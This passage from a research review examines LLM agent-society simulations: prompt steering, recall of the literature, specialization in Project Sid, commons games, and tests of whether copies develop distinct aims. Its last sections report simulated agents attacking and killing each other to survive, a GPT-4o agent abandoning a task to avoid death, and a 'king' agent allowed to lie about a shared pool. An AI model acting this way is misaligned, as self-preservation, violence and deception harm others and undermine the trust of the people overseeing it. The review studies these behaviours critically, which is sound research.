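*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with twelve open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. One variant of the naming game rewards players for choosing different names, so a group that still converged would be following the script rather than responding to the rewards.

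The central test used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, yet people often turn down low offers. In Bin Tareaf's variant, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so refusing any lower offer earned more. Each model faced the same offers, from 10 to 50 points. Only the one model trained in step-by-step reasoning began accepting offers at the right point. Two models' thresholds moved part of the way towards that point, two moved the wrong way, and three models never developed a clear threshold. Another developed one only after the payoffs changed, and it matched where people set theirs.

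That last model is the best candidate for recall. The others show that an agent that ignores its incentives may just be playing badly rather than reproducing a human result. Flint Ashery and colleagues had also seen signs of recall in this game when, in informal tests in early 2024, most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices. This is one reason the researchers prefer coordination games, where a player can't learn from the literature which option to pick.

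Bin Tareaf's naming game also shows how easily an experimenter can misread agreement. At first, every agent received the ten names in the same order. Copies of one model tend to favour the same entry in the same list, so groups seemed to form conventions with hardly any negotiation. When each agent's list was shuffled separately, seven of the eight models tested still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer reached agreement reliably. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the letters for every copy in every game, so this flaw does not affect their result.

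### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) checked 576 simulations of societies from 350 papers against six principles, whose initials form the name. The revised version reports that models guessed a study's purpose in 65.2% of cases and that 50.6% of prompts contained constraints that determined the outcome.

| Principle | What it requires | Simulations that met it |
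|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds, personalities or roles | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures the researcher made up | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
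| Realism | Researchers compare results with data about people | 36.1% |

Only 14 simulations met all six. These percentages exclude simulations whose papers gave too little information, and the researchers suspect that many of those simulations had problems.

The 65.2% figure is the share of correct answers when six models read each simulation's instructions and tried to identify the phenomenon and explain how it worked. Three models marked the answers. The figure measures how recognizable these experiments are to models from 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents in the original simulations often ran on much older models, which may not have recognized the same things. A current model may also have been trained on the paper that describes the simulation. An earlier check with older models gave 50.8%, and the researchers conclude that the problem grows as models become more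 capable, but the earlier check covered a different set of 39 papers.

The 50.6% figure is less reliable. The same six models judged whether a prompt contained anything that could steer agents towards the behaviour under study, which is a much weaker criterion than whether the prompt determined the outcome. Their judgements also differed widely, with GPT-5.6 flagging 72% of the simulations and Gemini 3.7 Flash flagging 27%.

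The researchers compared these verdicts with human judgements of 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa. If p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

When the models selected papers for the audit, they agreed with people on 97% of a sample, compared with 67.3% expected by chance (κ of about 0.91). Agreement on steering was lower, with an average κ of 0.49. One reason was that the models tended to count personality descriptions as steering, while people accepted them as a normal way to make agents different.

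The audit covers only simulations that claim to tell us something about people. Ashery and colleagues explicitly don't treat their copies as stand-ins for humans, so using identical agents would not be a flaw in their study. But steering and recognition matter for any claim that a behaviour is emergent, and the audit found that failures on each varied by topic. Among simulations of collaboration and division of labour, 13 of the 18 with enough information failed on steering and 7 on recognition. Among those of norms, institutions and culture, 8 of 20 failed on steering and 12 on recognition. So the prompt is the bigger concern when agents take up occupations, and the training data is the bigger concern when they form conventions.

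### What happened when researchers removed the steering

Under the audit's rule, an instruction counts as steering if the simulation could run without it but the reported effect would probably disappear. Altera's instruction to keep the same subgoal seems to qualify, since the Sid villagers could have gone on working without it. Only a rerun can show whether their steady occupations would have disappeared.

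*The PIMMUR Principles* reports reruns of five other published simulations. In one of them, Liu and others' study of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, which means favouring what they already thought. Without that instruction, the share of agents who came to believe the news fell from 56% to 33%. A third of the agents therefore still believed it, though the paper describes the drop as a collapse.

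The clearest evidence of recall from training data comes from Cisneros-Velarde's simulation of social balance, the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that three people will drift towards stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. The original prompts listed who liked whom, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the share of balanced trios fell from 61% to 34%. Agents who noticed that two of their friends were enemies usually kept both friendships. Adding conversation alone made almost no difference, while hiding the purpose of the experiment lowered the share of balanced trios by 26 percentage points.

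In a version of the telephone game, 15 agents passed a message down a line with instructions to be as accurate as possible. Without those instructions, the message drifted significantly faster, and its path was not statistically distinguishable from that of messages passed by agents told to be inaccurate. Of the five, this one came closest to a reversal.

A fourth study, by Cho and others, tested whether models follow the majority by telling an agent how many others had chosen each answer. This tendency weakened when the agent instead talked with others who favoured a different answer, and in some configurations it vanished. That may not mean the original effect was artificial, because a conversation also conveys the majority less precisely than a count does. De Marzo's experiments on majority-following also listed other agents' opinions in the prompt, but agents in the group had actually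 chosen those opinions, and each answer changed the list for the next agent.

The fifth result held. In an earlier simulation by De Marzo and others, new agents saw how many friends everyone had before choosing their own, and a few agents became very popular. The same pattern appeared when new agents chatted with everyone and chose friends based on their impressions.

Four of the five effects weakened or changed, but the researchers had chosen studies that broke at least one of the rules on steering and recognition and had published code, so this rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 576 would fail. None of the five studies was about occupations or the naming game.

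### A law that holds for coin-flippers

Some results follow from how the simulation works and don't need steering or recall. Itkin found an example in EconAgent, a simulated economy in which agents running on GPT models decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. The EconAgent paper had reported that the simulation reproduced Okun's law, which links higher unemployment to lower output, and the Phillips curve, which links it to lower inflation.

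Itkin rebuilt the economy and replaced the agents with workers who flipped a coin each month. Okun's law still appeared, with a correlation of −0.998, even stronger than the published −0.918. Output in EconAgent depends almost entirely on how many agents work, so it falls when fewer of them work, whatever their reasons. Finding Okun's law in the simulation is therefore not evidence of how the agents think.

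The Phillips curve passed the same test. Wages in EconAgent respond to shortages and surpluses of goods, not directly to employment, so the curve appears only if agents behave in a particular way, such as working more when prices rise. But it depended heavily on the prompt. Itkin used small formulas fitted to thousands of decisions by a DeepSeek model. When the model answered without reasoning first, the correlation was −0.43, but it changed to +0.04 when the prompt gave the same inflation figure in stronger language. With reasoning, the values were −0.73 and −0.66. A result can therefore come from the agents' behaviour and still depend mostly on how the prompt is worded.

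The same screen is useful for the experiments on specialization. Altera measured how varied the villagers' roles were and how long they lasted. Both measures would be high even if each agent picked an occupation at random at the start, kept it and ignored its neighbours. The claim that occupations emerged through interaction therefore depends on the comparison with villages that lacked the social awareness module, and that comparison had only three runs per condition. The naming game has a better measure, because agents choosing at random from ten letters would match only 10% of the time, however long they played.

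Measures that rely on a language model's judgement need a separate check. GPT-4o decided which Sid villagers were farmers and which were engineers, and Altera reports no comparison with human labels like the one in the audit. Six newer models disagreed so much about the same prompts that another model might well have assigned some villagers different occupations.

Small changes in presentation can also affect behaviour. In Bin Tareaf's tests, showing agents their personality as a table instead of a sentence stopped one model from forming conventions at all. Listing two actions in the opposite order lowered another model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. But changes that only rearranged information affected behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to what the agents were told or how they were set up. Bin Tareaf considers the formation of conventions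 the only robust result of the tests.

### Institutions from nothing

Altera's researchers acknowledge that their agents can't show how democracy, money or systems of communication first arise, because the agents run on models trained on existing human knowledge. A better prompt would not remove this limit. The researchers add that the agents lack strong innate drives, such as survival and curiosity, which they believe a society needs in order to develop.

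This means the villagers can't be said to have invented their occupations or institutions. A villager who takes up farming already knew about it, and the villagers who voted on taxes received a constitution and an election manager in advance. But this doesn't settle how a group divides up occupations that its members already know about. If someone moves to a new town and opens a bakery because it has none, the town's need explains the choice, even though the person already knew about baking.

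*The PIMMUR Principles* suggests limiting agents' prior knowledge by using models trained only on historical text. One such model, Talkie-13B, came out in 2026 but was trained only on text up to about 1930. That text predates Lewis's book and every study of the naming game, so if copies of the model formed conventions in the same way, they would not be reproducing those studies. The text would still cover bakers and elections, so the model couldn't show institutions arising from nothing. Experiments with people have a similar problem. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

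### What a convincing test would include

For conventions, researchers would need to know what a copy prefers before it interacts with others. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), a naming-game study with 16 agents on fixed networks, checked this by collecting 2,000 first choices made without any memory. This is a sensible start, but a similar check found no clear preference between Q and M in Llama 3.1, and its groups still always chose M. A full test would also measure how copies respond to different histories, shuffle every list, and include a version in which agreement loses points.

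To test this for occupations, researchers could rebuild the Sid village and remove every sentence from the prompts that the agents can work without. They could then restore the sentences one at a time, sometimes in reversed form, to measure what each contributes. Before the run, they should also prompt the model that drives the villagers to guess what the experiment is about, because a newer model's guess is weak evidence of what the villagers' model could guess.

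The results would then need to be compared with those from much simpler villagers. Some could choose occupations at random, and others could follow a fixed rule, such as taking up whichever trade has the fewest workers. If the copies did no better than the random villagers, interaction would have added nothing. If they only matched the villagers following the fixed rule, interaction would matter, but the language model might make no difference. Riedl used baselines without coordination in the number-guessing game for the same reason. Riedl and Rosas describe further checks on that result, such as looking only at early rounds and accounting for how well a slowly changing quantity can be predicted from its own past values.

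The normal and altered versions each need at least four separate villages. Eight villages can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if all four normal villages had more varied roles than all four altered ones, the p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03. If the two groups overlapped in how varied their roles were, four villages per version would not be enough. The people who label the occupations should not know which version they are looking at, and they should use what the agents did as well as what they planned.

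Some claims need more checks than others. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) advises testing several families of models before making claims about language models in general, because the same change can greatly alter one model's results without affecting another's. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) points out that open-ended simulations involve more choices about communication and memory that could affect the result. For example, a Minecraft village involves far more of these choices than a game with ten letters.

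The most direct evidence would come from interfering with a simulated village while it runs. Researchers could make its only farmer stop farming halfway through and count how often a neighbour takes up farming, compared with villages where the farmer carries on. If villagers' occupations were random, losing the farmer would not make a neighbour more likely to start farming.

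## Do the specialists come to have different aims?

Even if a rebuilt Sid village showed that copies take up occupations in response to each other, its farmers and guards might all still have the same aim. On one view, specialists only divide the work towards a common aim, and a farmer would stop farming once the village no longer needed it. On the other, a specialist's role and memories give it a separate aim, so that a farmer comes to care about the farm whatever happens to the village. Few experiments can distinguish between these views, and the one relevant result from *Project Sid* fits the first. Copies with the same values can also come into conflict if researchers instruct each one to look after itself.

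### Four tests

The baker who wants to feed the village and the one who has come to value baking for itself would respond differently to four changes:

| Change | A baker who wants to feed the village | A baker who wants to bake |
|---|---|---|
| The village's goal changes from comfort to defence | Bakes rations or joins the guard | Bakes the same cakes as before |
| A trader starts delivering free bread | Looks for other useful work | Goes on baking |
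| The baker swaps jobs with the carpenter, or loses its memories of baking | Settles into the new job | Drifts back to the oven |
| The oven burns wood that the village needs for the winter | Lets the oven go cold | Keeps it burning |

A copy could fail any of these tests without having an aim of its own. It might not have noticed the trader, or its prompt might require it to keep its job. In a fair test, the copy must know about the change and be free to respond to it.

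The third test works better on copies than on people, because copies have the same weights, while two people who lost all memory of their jobs would still have different brains. Once researchers have also removed every difference in prompt, memory and position, the copies are interchangeable, and any remaining preference comes from the model and is shared by all of them. If one copy has an aim that the others lack, something in its context must be sustaining it. Researchers could identify the source by removing the context piece by piece, or by moving a farmer's memories into an agent that has only mined.

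### The tests in Project Sid

Only the first test has a counterpart in *Project Sid*. When Altera changed only the sentence that stated the community goal, some occupations changed too. For example, the military villages had strategists and the artistic ones had curators. The first view predicts this, because a village whose goal is to make art has little need for a strategist.

But each village had its goal from the start, so no agent had to abandon an established role. The comparison doesn't show that an agent that had long planned defences would turn to art if the goal changed halfway through. The result was also close to what Altera had asked for, since its prompt called for a subgoal aligned with the community goal.

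The subgoals support the same conclusion. Nearly all the examples printed in the paper mention the village as the beneficiary. The farmer farms to secure the village's food supply, and an explorer looks for rare items to improve the village's museum. The exception is the engineer, whose plan for an automated farm mentions only the food supply. An agent that had come to value farming for its own sake might have stopped mentioning the village, but the same prompt encouraged agents to keep mentioning it.

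Altera ran none of the other three tests. The agent that went from breeding animals to gathering wood, stone and iron may have switched because the village had enough food, but the example doesn't include what its neighbours were doing. To run the tests, researchers would first have to delete the instruction to keep a subgoal until it has been accomplished, because otherwise a farmer that kept farming beside a chest full of free bread might only be following its prompt. They could then provide the free bread, have the farmer and the miner trade places, or flood the mine whenever someone waters the fields.

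### One set of values, several beneficiaries

The Sid villagers at least had a goal that was meant to benefit only the village. Many other simulations give every agent an identically worded goal, but each agent pursues it for itself.

Suppose two copies, Ada and Ben, find one loaf of bread, and both have been told to "get as much food as you can for yourself". Their weights and instructions are identical, but they compete for the loaf because "yourself" means Ada in one case and Ben in the other. If both had been told to "get as much food as you can for Ada", Ben would give her the loaf. Philosophers call the first goal agent-relative, because what counts as achieving it depends on who has it, and the second agent-neutral. "Maximize your own points" is agent-relative, so a population of copies with this goal can be full of conflict even though they all have the same values. This conflict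 can arise without specialization or shared history. If Ada and Ben traded places, each would do what the other had done.

A copy's circumstances can have a similar effect, as when Kade stole from the agent that had burned down its home in Emergence World.

Piatti and colleagues (2024) built a test of such conflicts called GovSim in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its best-known version, the agents are fishermen who share a lake. According to *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which reuses the simulation, they alternate between choosing their catches simultaneously and talking freely. A run lasts up to 12 months and ends early if the stock collapses. The *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes five agents running on one model, each trying to catch as much as possible and to survive, while the group needs the fish to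 last.

Only the most capable models of 2024 ever kept the stock going, and the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Some of the failures probably came from not thinking ahead. Groups did significantly better with a prompt based on "universalization", the moral idea of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. The prompt told each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Each copy could have worked out this consequence for itself, and the prompt didn't give it any new values. Letting the agents talk to each other also helped a great deal.

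A later result fits this explanation. In runs where the agents could not talk, Yuan and colleagues recorded a total catch of 400 with their prompt for reasoning about the scene and 207 with one for predicting the other agents. Agents with the same self-interested goal can therefore do much better or worse depending on how they reason about their shared situation.

### Equals and kings

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, used a related game in which the conflict of interest is easy to calculate. Four copies of one model share a pool of $120. In each of 12 rounds, every copy takes up to $30 in steps of $3. The remainder then doubles, up to the original $120, unless less than $12 is left, in which case the pool is gone. A copy that takes z dollars, when R dollars remain after everyone has taken, earns

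z/3 + R/4.

Taking another $3 adds 1 to a copy's earnings but subtracts 0.75 because less remains, so the copy gains 0.25 in that round. Each of the other three copies loses 0.75. All four have the same formula, but each has a small incentive to take more than is best for the others.

This didn't stop them from cooperating. When all four copies had equal rights, five of the six models in the main comparison kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. The exception, OpenAI's o4-mini, did so in 40% of runs.

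Borah then made one copy king. The king chose last, after seeing what the three "peasants" had taken, and could take everything that was left. Only GPT-4o still survived every run. The reasoning model o3 survived 40% of runs, and the other four models survived none. Copies of GPT-4o-mini had shared the pool without trouble as equals, but with a king they emptied it in the first round because the king took 96% of what the peasants left.

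A king that wanted only to enrich itself would not have done this, which is a reason to doubt that power had given the king an aim of its own. If each peasant takes $15, then $75 remains. The king can take all of it and earn 25, but then it earns nothing in later rounds. If it takes $15 instead, it earns 20 and can do the same in every later round, for a total of 240. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the kings took little for most of the game and a large share in the last round, when doing so could no longer reduce their later earnings. That is closer to intelligent selfishness than GPT-4o-mini's behaviour. All six models chose the patient strategy at least 92% of the time when Borah asked about it separately, so the impatient kings had failed to use a strategy they could work out.

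The kings' reasoning changed too, but only in the version of the game where the king could also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool. Borah had people label samples of the agents' reasoning as concerned with the group or with the agent itself. In that version, GPT-4o's reasoning was labeled as concerned with the group 88% of the time for peasants and 50% for kings. When the king couldn't lie, the figures were 87% and 90%. These figures are rough because each is based on only ten samples.

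Since the king and the peasants had the same weights, the difference must come from their positions in the game and how the prompt labeled those positions. This comes close to the third test, but no copy changed positions during a game. Researchers could make one of the peasants king after six rounds, let it keep its memories, and see whether it took up the king's habits or kept its own.

### Agents without instructions to survive

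The agents in these games had a payoff to pursue. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave their agents no goal, to see what they would do. Their simulation is modelled on Sugarscape, a classic 1996 artificial society in which simple agents gather food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay where it is, and gains 50 from each energy source it reaches. It can talk, share energy, use 150 units to produce an offspring, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt contained these rules, including that an agent dies when its energy runs out, but no instruction to stay alive.

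In the harshest version, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. Masumori and Ikegami ran it with and without telling each agent, in one additional sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | With the "game" sentence | Trials with sharing | With the "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
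| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

One agent apologized before attacking and explained that it needed energy to survive. Masumori and Ikegami describe the attacks as evidence of genuine survival instincts. In early tests, they saw similar behaviour with milder wordings than "attack and kill", so the violent phrase was probably not the cause.

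The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, and the reported spread also fits six trials per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the extra sentence and in one with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami argue that because GPT-4o attacked less when it treated the situation as a game, its attacks in the other trials may have reflected a real drive to survive. But if one sentence can remove most of the attacks, they may depend more on the kind of story the model infers from the prompt, and a prompt about dying agents that can kill for energy resembles a lot of fiction. Either way, two copies of GPT-4o that attack each other are behaving alike, so the experiment doesn't show copies developing different aims. It does show that a one-model population can turn violent without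 being explicitly told to be selfish, and that this depends heavily on the model.

The reproduction experiment comes closer to showing differences between copies. To limit costs, it used only GPT-4o-mini, and it removed attacking and sharing. Although every agent had the same prompt, most reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units, while a substantial minority saved much more first. Masumori and Ikegami describe these as diverse reproductive strategies.

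Random choice could produce the same result. If every agent with enough energy to reproduce has the same moderate chance of doing so at each step, some will reproduce at once and a few will happen to wait a long time, collecting energy meanwhile. The study also found that agents with a higher average energy at reproduction varied more from one birth to the next, a pattern biologists also see in animal populations. Chance would produce this too, because a single very late birth raises both an agent's average and its variation. To show that agents had lasting strategies, one would have to check whether those that waited before their first offspring also waited before their second.

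Some agents may nevertheless have had lasting habits. The appendix shows the memory of an agent from another experiment, with notes from the last three steps. The notes are nearly identical, and all are about assessing the environment and preparing for "potential future reproduction". The agent has 343 units of energy, more than twice the energy needed to produce an offspring, but chooses to stay where it is. Like the Sid farmer, it may be persisting mainly because it keeps copying its own text.

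Another experiment resembles the fourth test but replaces the common good with an assigned task. The agents had 20 steps to fetch a treasure in the north, and in one version the prompt warned that they would have to cross poison that would kill them soon after they stepped on it. GPT-4o went for the treasure in every trial when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went. GPT-4o's refusals look like a preference for survival over the task, but they could also come from an agent that wants only the treasure and expects to die before reaching it. In that case survival would be only a subgoal. A test in which the agent could certainly deliver the treasure before dying would distinguish the two explanations.

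### Values that researchers wrote in

Researchers can give agents different values by writing them into the prompts, which can affect what they do. *Human Values Matter* (2026) reports that changing how much agents valued benevolence moved a community with limited resources from cooperation to betrayal. It is harder to show that differences in values can develop among copies that start without them, and most studies of diverse values don't test for this.

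Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, ran communities of 4, 10 and 30 agents, all on Llama 3.1 70B. The agents' values came from a standard psychological list of ten, including benevolence, power and security. To give an agent a value, they had the model write a story about an ethical dilemma that reflected the value, then draw a personal creed from the story. A person had decided beforehand which values each dilemma involved, although Huang and colleagues describe the agents as discovering their values.

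After 25 rounds of conversation, each agent proposed two rules for its community, and the researchers sorted the rules by the political philosopher whose ideas they most resembled. Among agents with assigned values, 80.3% of the rules resembled Rousseau's ideas, emphasizing cooperation and consensus, and 15.7% resembled Locke's, emphasizing individual rights and fair procedures. Agents that valued power or security were more likely to propose rules about hierarchy and order. In the control groups, which had no assigned values, nearly 90% of the rules resembled Rousseau's ideas.

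The assigned values therefore shifted only about one rule in ten away from what the copies would have proposed anyway. The control groups are more relevant to whether different aims can develop by themselves, and their rules show little sign of it. But the agents never held a binding vote on the rules or had to live under them, so proposing a rule had no consequences for them. The agents also regularly answered short surveys about their values, but the paper gives no figures from those surveys.

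Simulated characters often fail to take on the values they are assigned. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) based 1,200 characters on real people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. The characters debated subjects such as the retirement age and AI in hiring, in runs with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Gemma model. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the outset, and only 2–7% drifted noticeably over repeated conversations. The setup made change easy, since each character recorded after every conversation whether it meant to revise its values, and later prompts included that record. These results also come from what the characters said, but they make it less likely that ordinary conversation quickly gives copies new values.

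*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (Liu, 2026) makes a stronger claim, citing earlier research as showing that agents form stances that can override their preset identities. The main examples in that research, *Beyond Preset Identities* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), are much milder. Thirty simulated residents, all using the same model in any one run, discussed a plan for a waste incinerator. The researchers had made ten of them environmental advocates, ten supporters of economic growth and ten neutral. At the end, each resident rated its position from 1 for growth to 7 for the environment.

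In one set of interviews, eight environmental advocates moved from 7 to 6 after a newcomer made emotional appeals about jobs. They acknowledged the economic concerns but distrusted the newcomer and stayed on the environmental side. In a separate test, 12 of 30 residents changed groups after hearing factual arguments for the environment. This result is closer to overriding an identity, but the count would also include neutral residents who picked a side.

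Much of the movement didn't depend on the other residents. In repeated runs with GPT-4o, agents that neither talked to each other nor met the newcomer still ended an average of 0.84 points away from their assigned positions. Conversation among residents raised the average to 0.97, and the most effective arguments raised it to 1.30. The neutral residents ended on the environmental side in every condition, even without conversation. This suggests that much of the movement came from GPT-4o's own leanings, which every copy shares. The residents also only stated opinions and never had to make an actual sacrifice, such as giving up a job for cleaner air.

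### Copies that start without assigned values

Liu's own agents start out identical. Each has a set of possible moods, such as calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic, and a table of probabilities for moving from one to another. After each action, the agent reflects on what it did, and the program adjusts the table to match. An agent that becomes slightly more impulsive will act more impulsively, reflect on that, and become more impulsive still.

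In a version without a language model, tables that started out identical settled into different, stable patterns, but not when agents' reflections could not change the table. In interviews, agents voiced by DeepSeek's chat model expressed these differences by describing themselves in distinct ways. The agents shared a model and had no assigned personalities, but Liu had built in a mechanism that amplifies small differences. Liu measured moods and self-descriptions, and agents with different temperaments can still want the same thing.

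The best evidence for unassigned differences that affect a choice with trade-offs comes from an older study, *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (2024). Lai, Potter and colleagues put ten copies of Claude 2.1 in a simulated cocktail party for 30 rounds, without assigning them roles, relationships or goals. The copies chose whom to invite, whether to accept and when to leave. Over time, they talked more often with fewer partners. Pairs that had talked more than five times moved slowly away from the group's average topic, while other pairs moved towards it.

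Lai and colleagues describe this as distinct perspectives emerging, but friends who talk about different things can have the same values. The pattern also may not hold for other models. In Huang's control groups, at a similar simulated party, copies of Llama formed loose clusters and often stopped talking to a partner after one or two conversations.

Lai and colleagues then had some of the copies play a public goods game. Two players each get $100 and decide how much to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 30%, and the players split it equally. Each dollar a player puts in brings back 65 cents, so the player loses 35 cents and its partner gains 65. If both put in everything, each ends up with $130. If one puts in everything and the other nothing, the first ends up with $65 and the second with $165.

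Copies that had not been at the party contributed an average of $72.50. A pair that had often talked there averaged $87.80, and a pair that had never talked to each other averaged $97. Both pairs had become more generous, so on this measure the party moved the copies in the same direction even as some of their conversations diverged. Friendship between the two players can't be the main reason, because the strangers gave more. The players often wrote about trust and the benefit of the group. Some of the effect might come from having a long, friendly conversation in the context. Lai and colleagues didn't test copies that had written or read as much by themselves.

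The difference between the two pairs is more relevant to the question of aims. It is about $9, which is unlikely to be random noise in the repeated games, and Lai and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the personalities of particular agents. Both pairs included agent 1, which gave all of its $100 in a related experiment before it met a selfish player. If it did the same here, its regular partner, agent 10, gave about $76, and the stranger, agent 6, gave about $94. Two copies with the same weights and no assigned roles would then have given away clearly different amounts of their own money because of what had happened to them at a party.

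Even so, they may have wanted the same things. A player that expects its partner to give little may give less itself, even if it cares just as much about the common good. Expectations clearly matter in this game, since the contributions of copies that hadn't been at the party fell from $72.50 to $34 after a single game with a selfish player. The comparison also involves only two pairs from one party, so repeating the games makes the averages more precise but doesn't add pairs with different histories.

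Lai and colleagues could separate expectations from values by telling each player in advance what its partner would give. If agent 10 still gave less than agent 6, they could swap the two agents' memories and see whether the difference moved with the memories.
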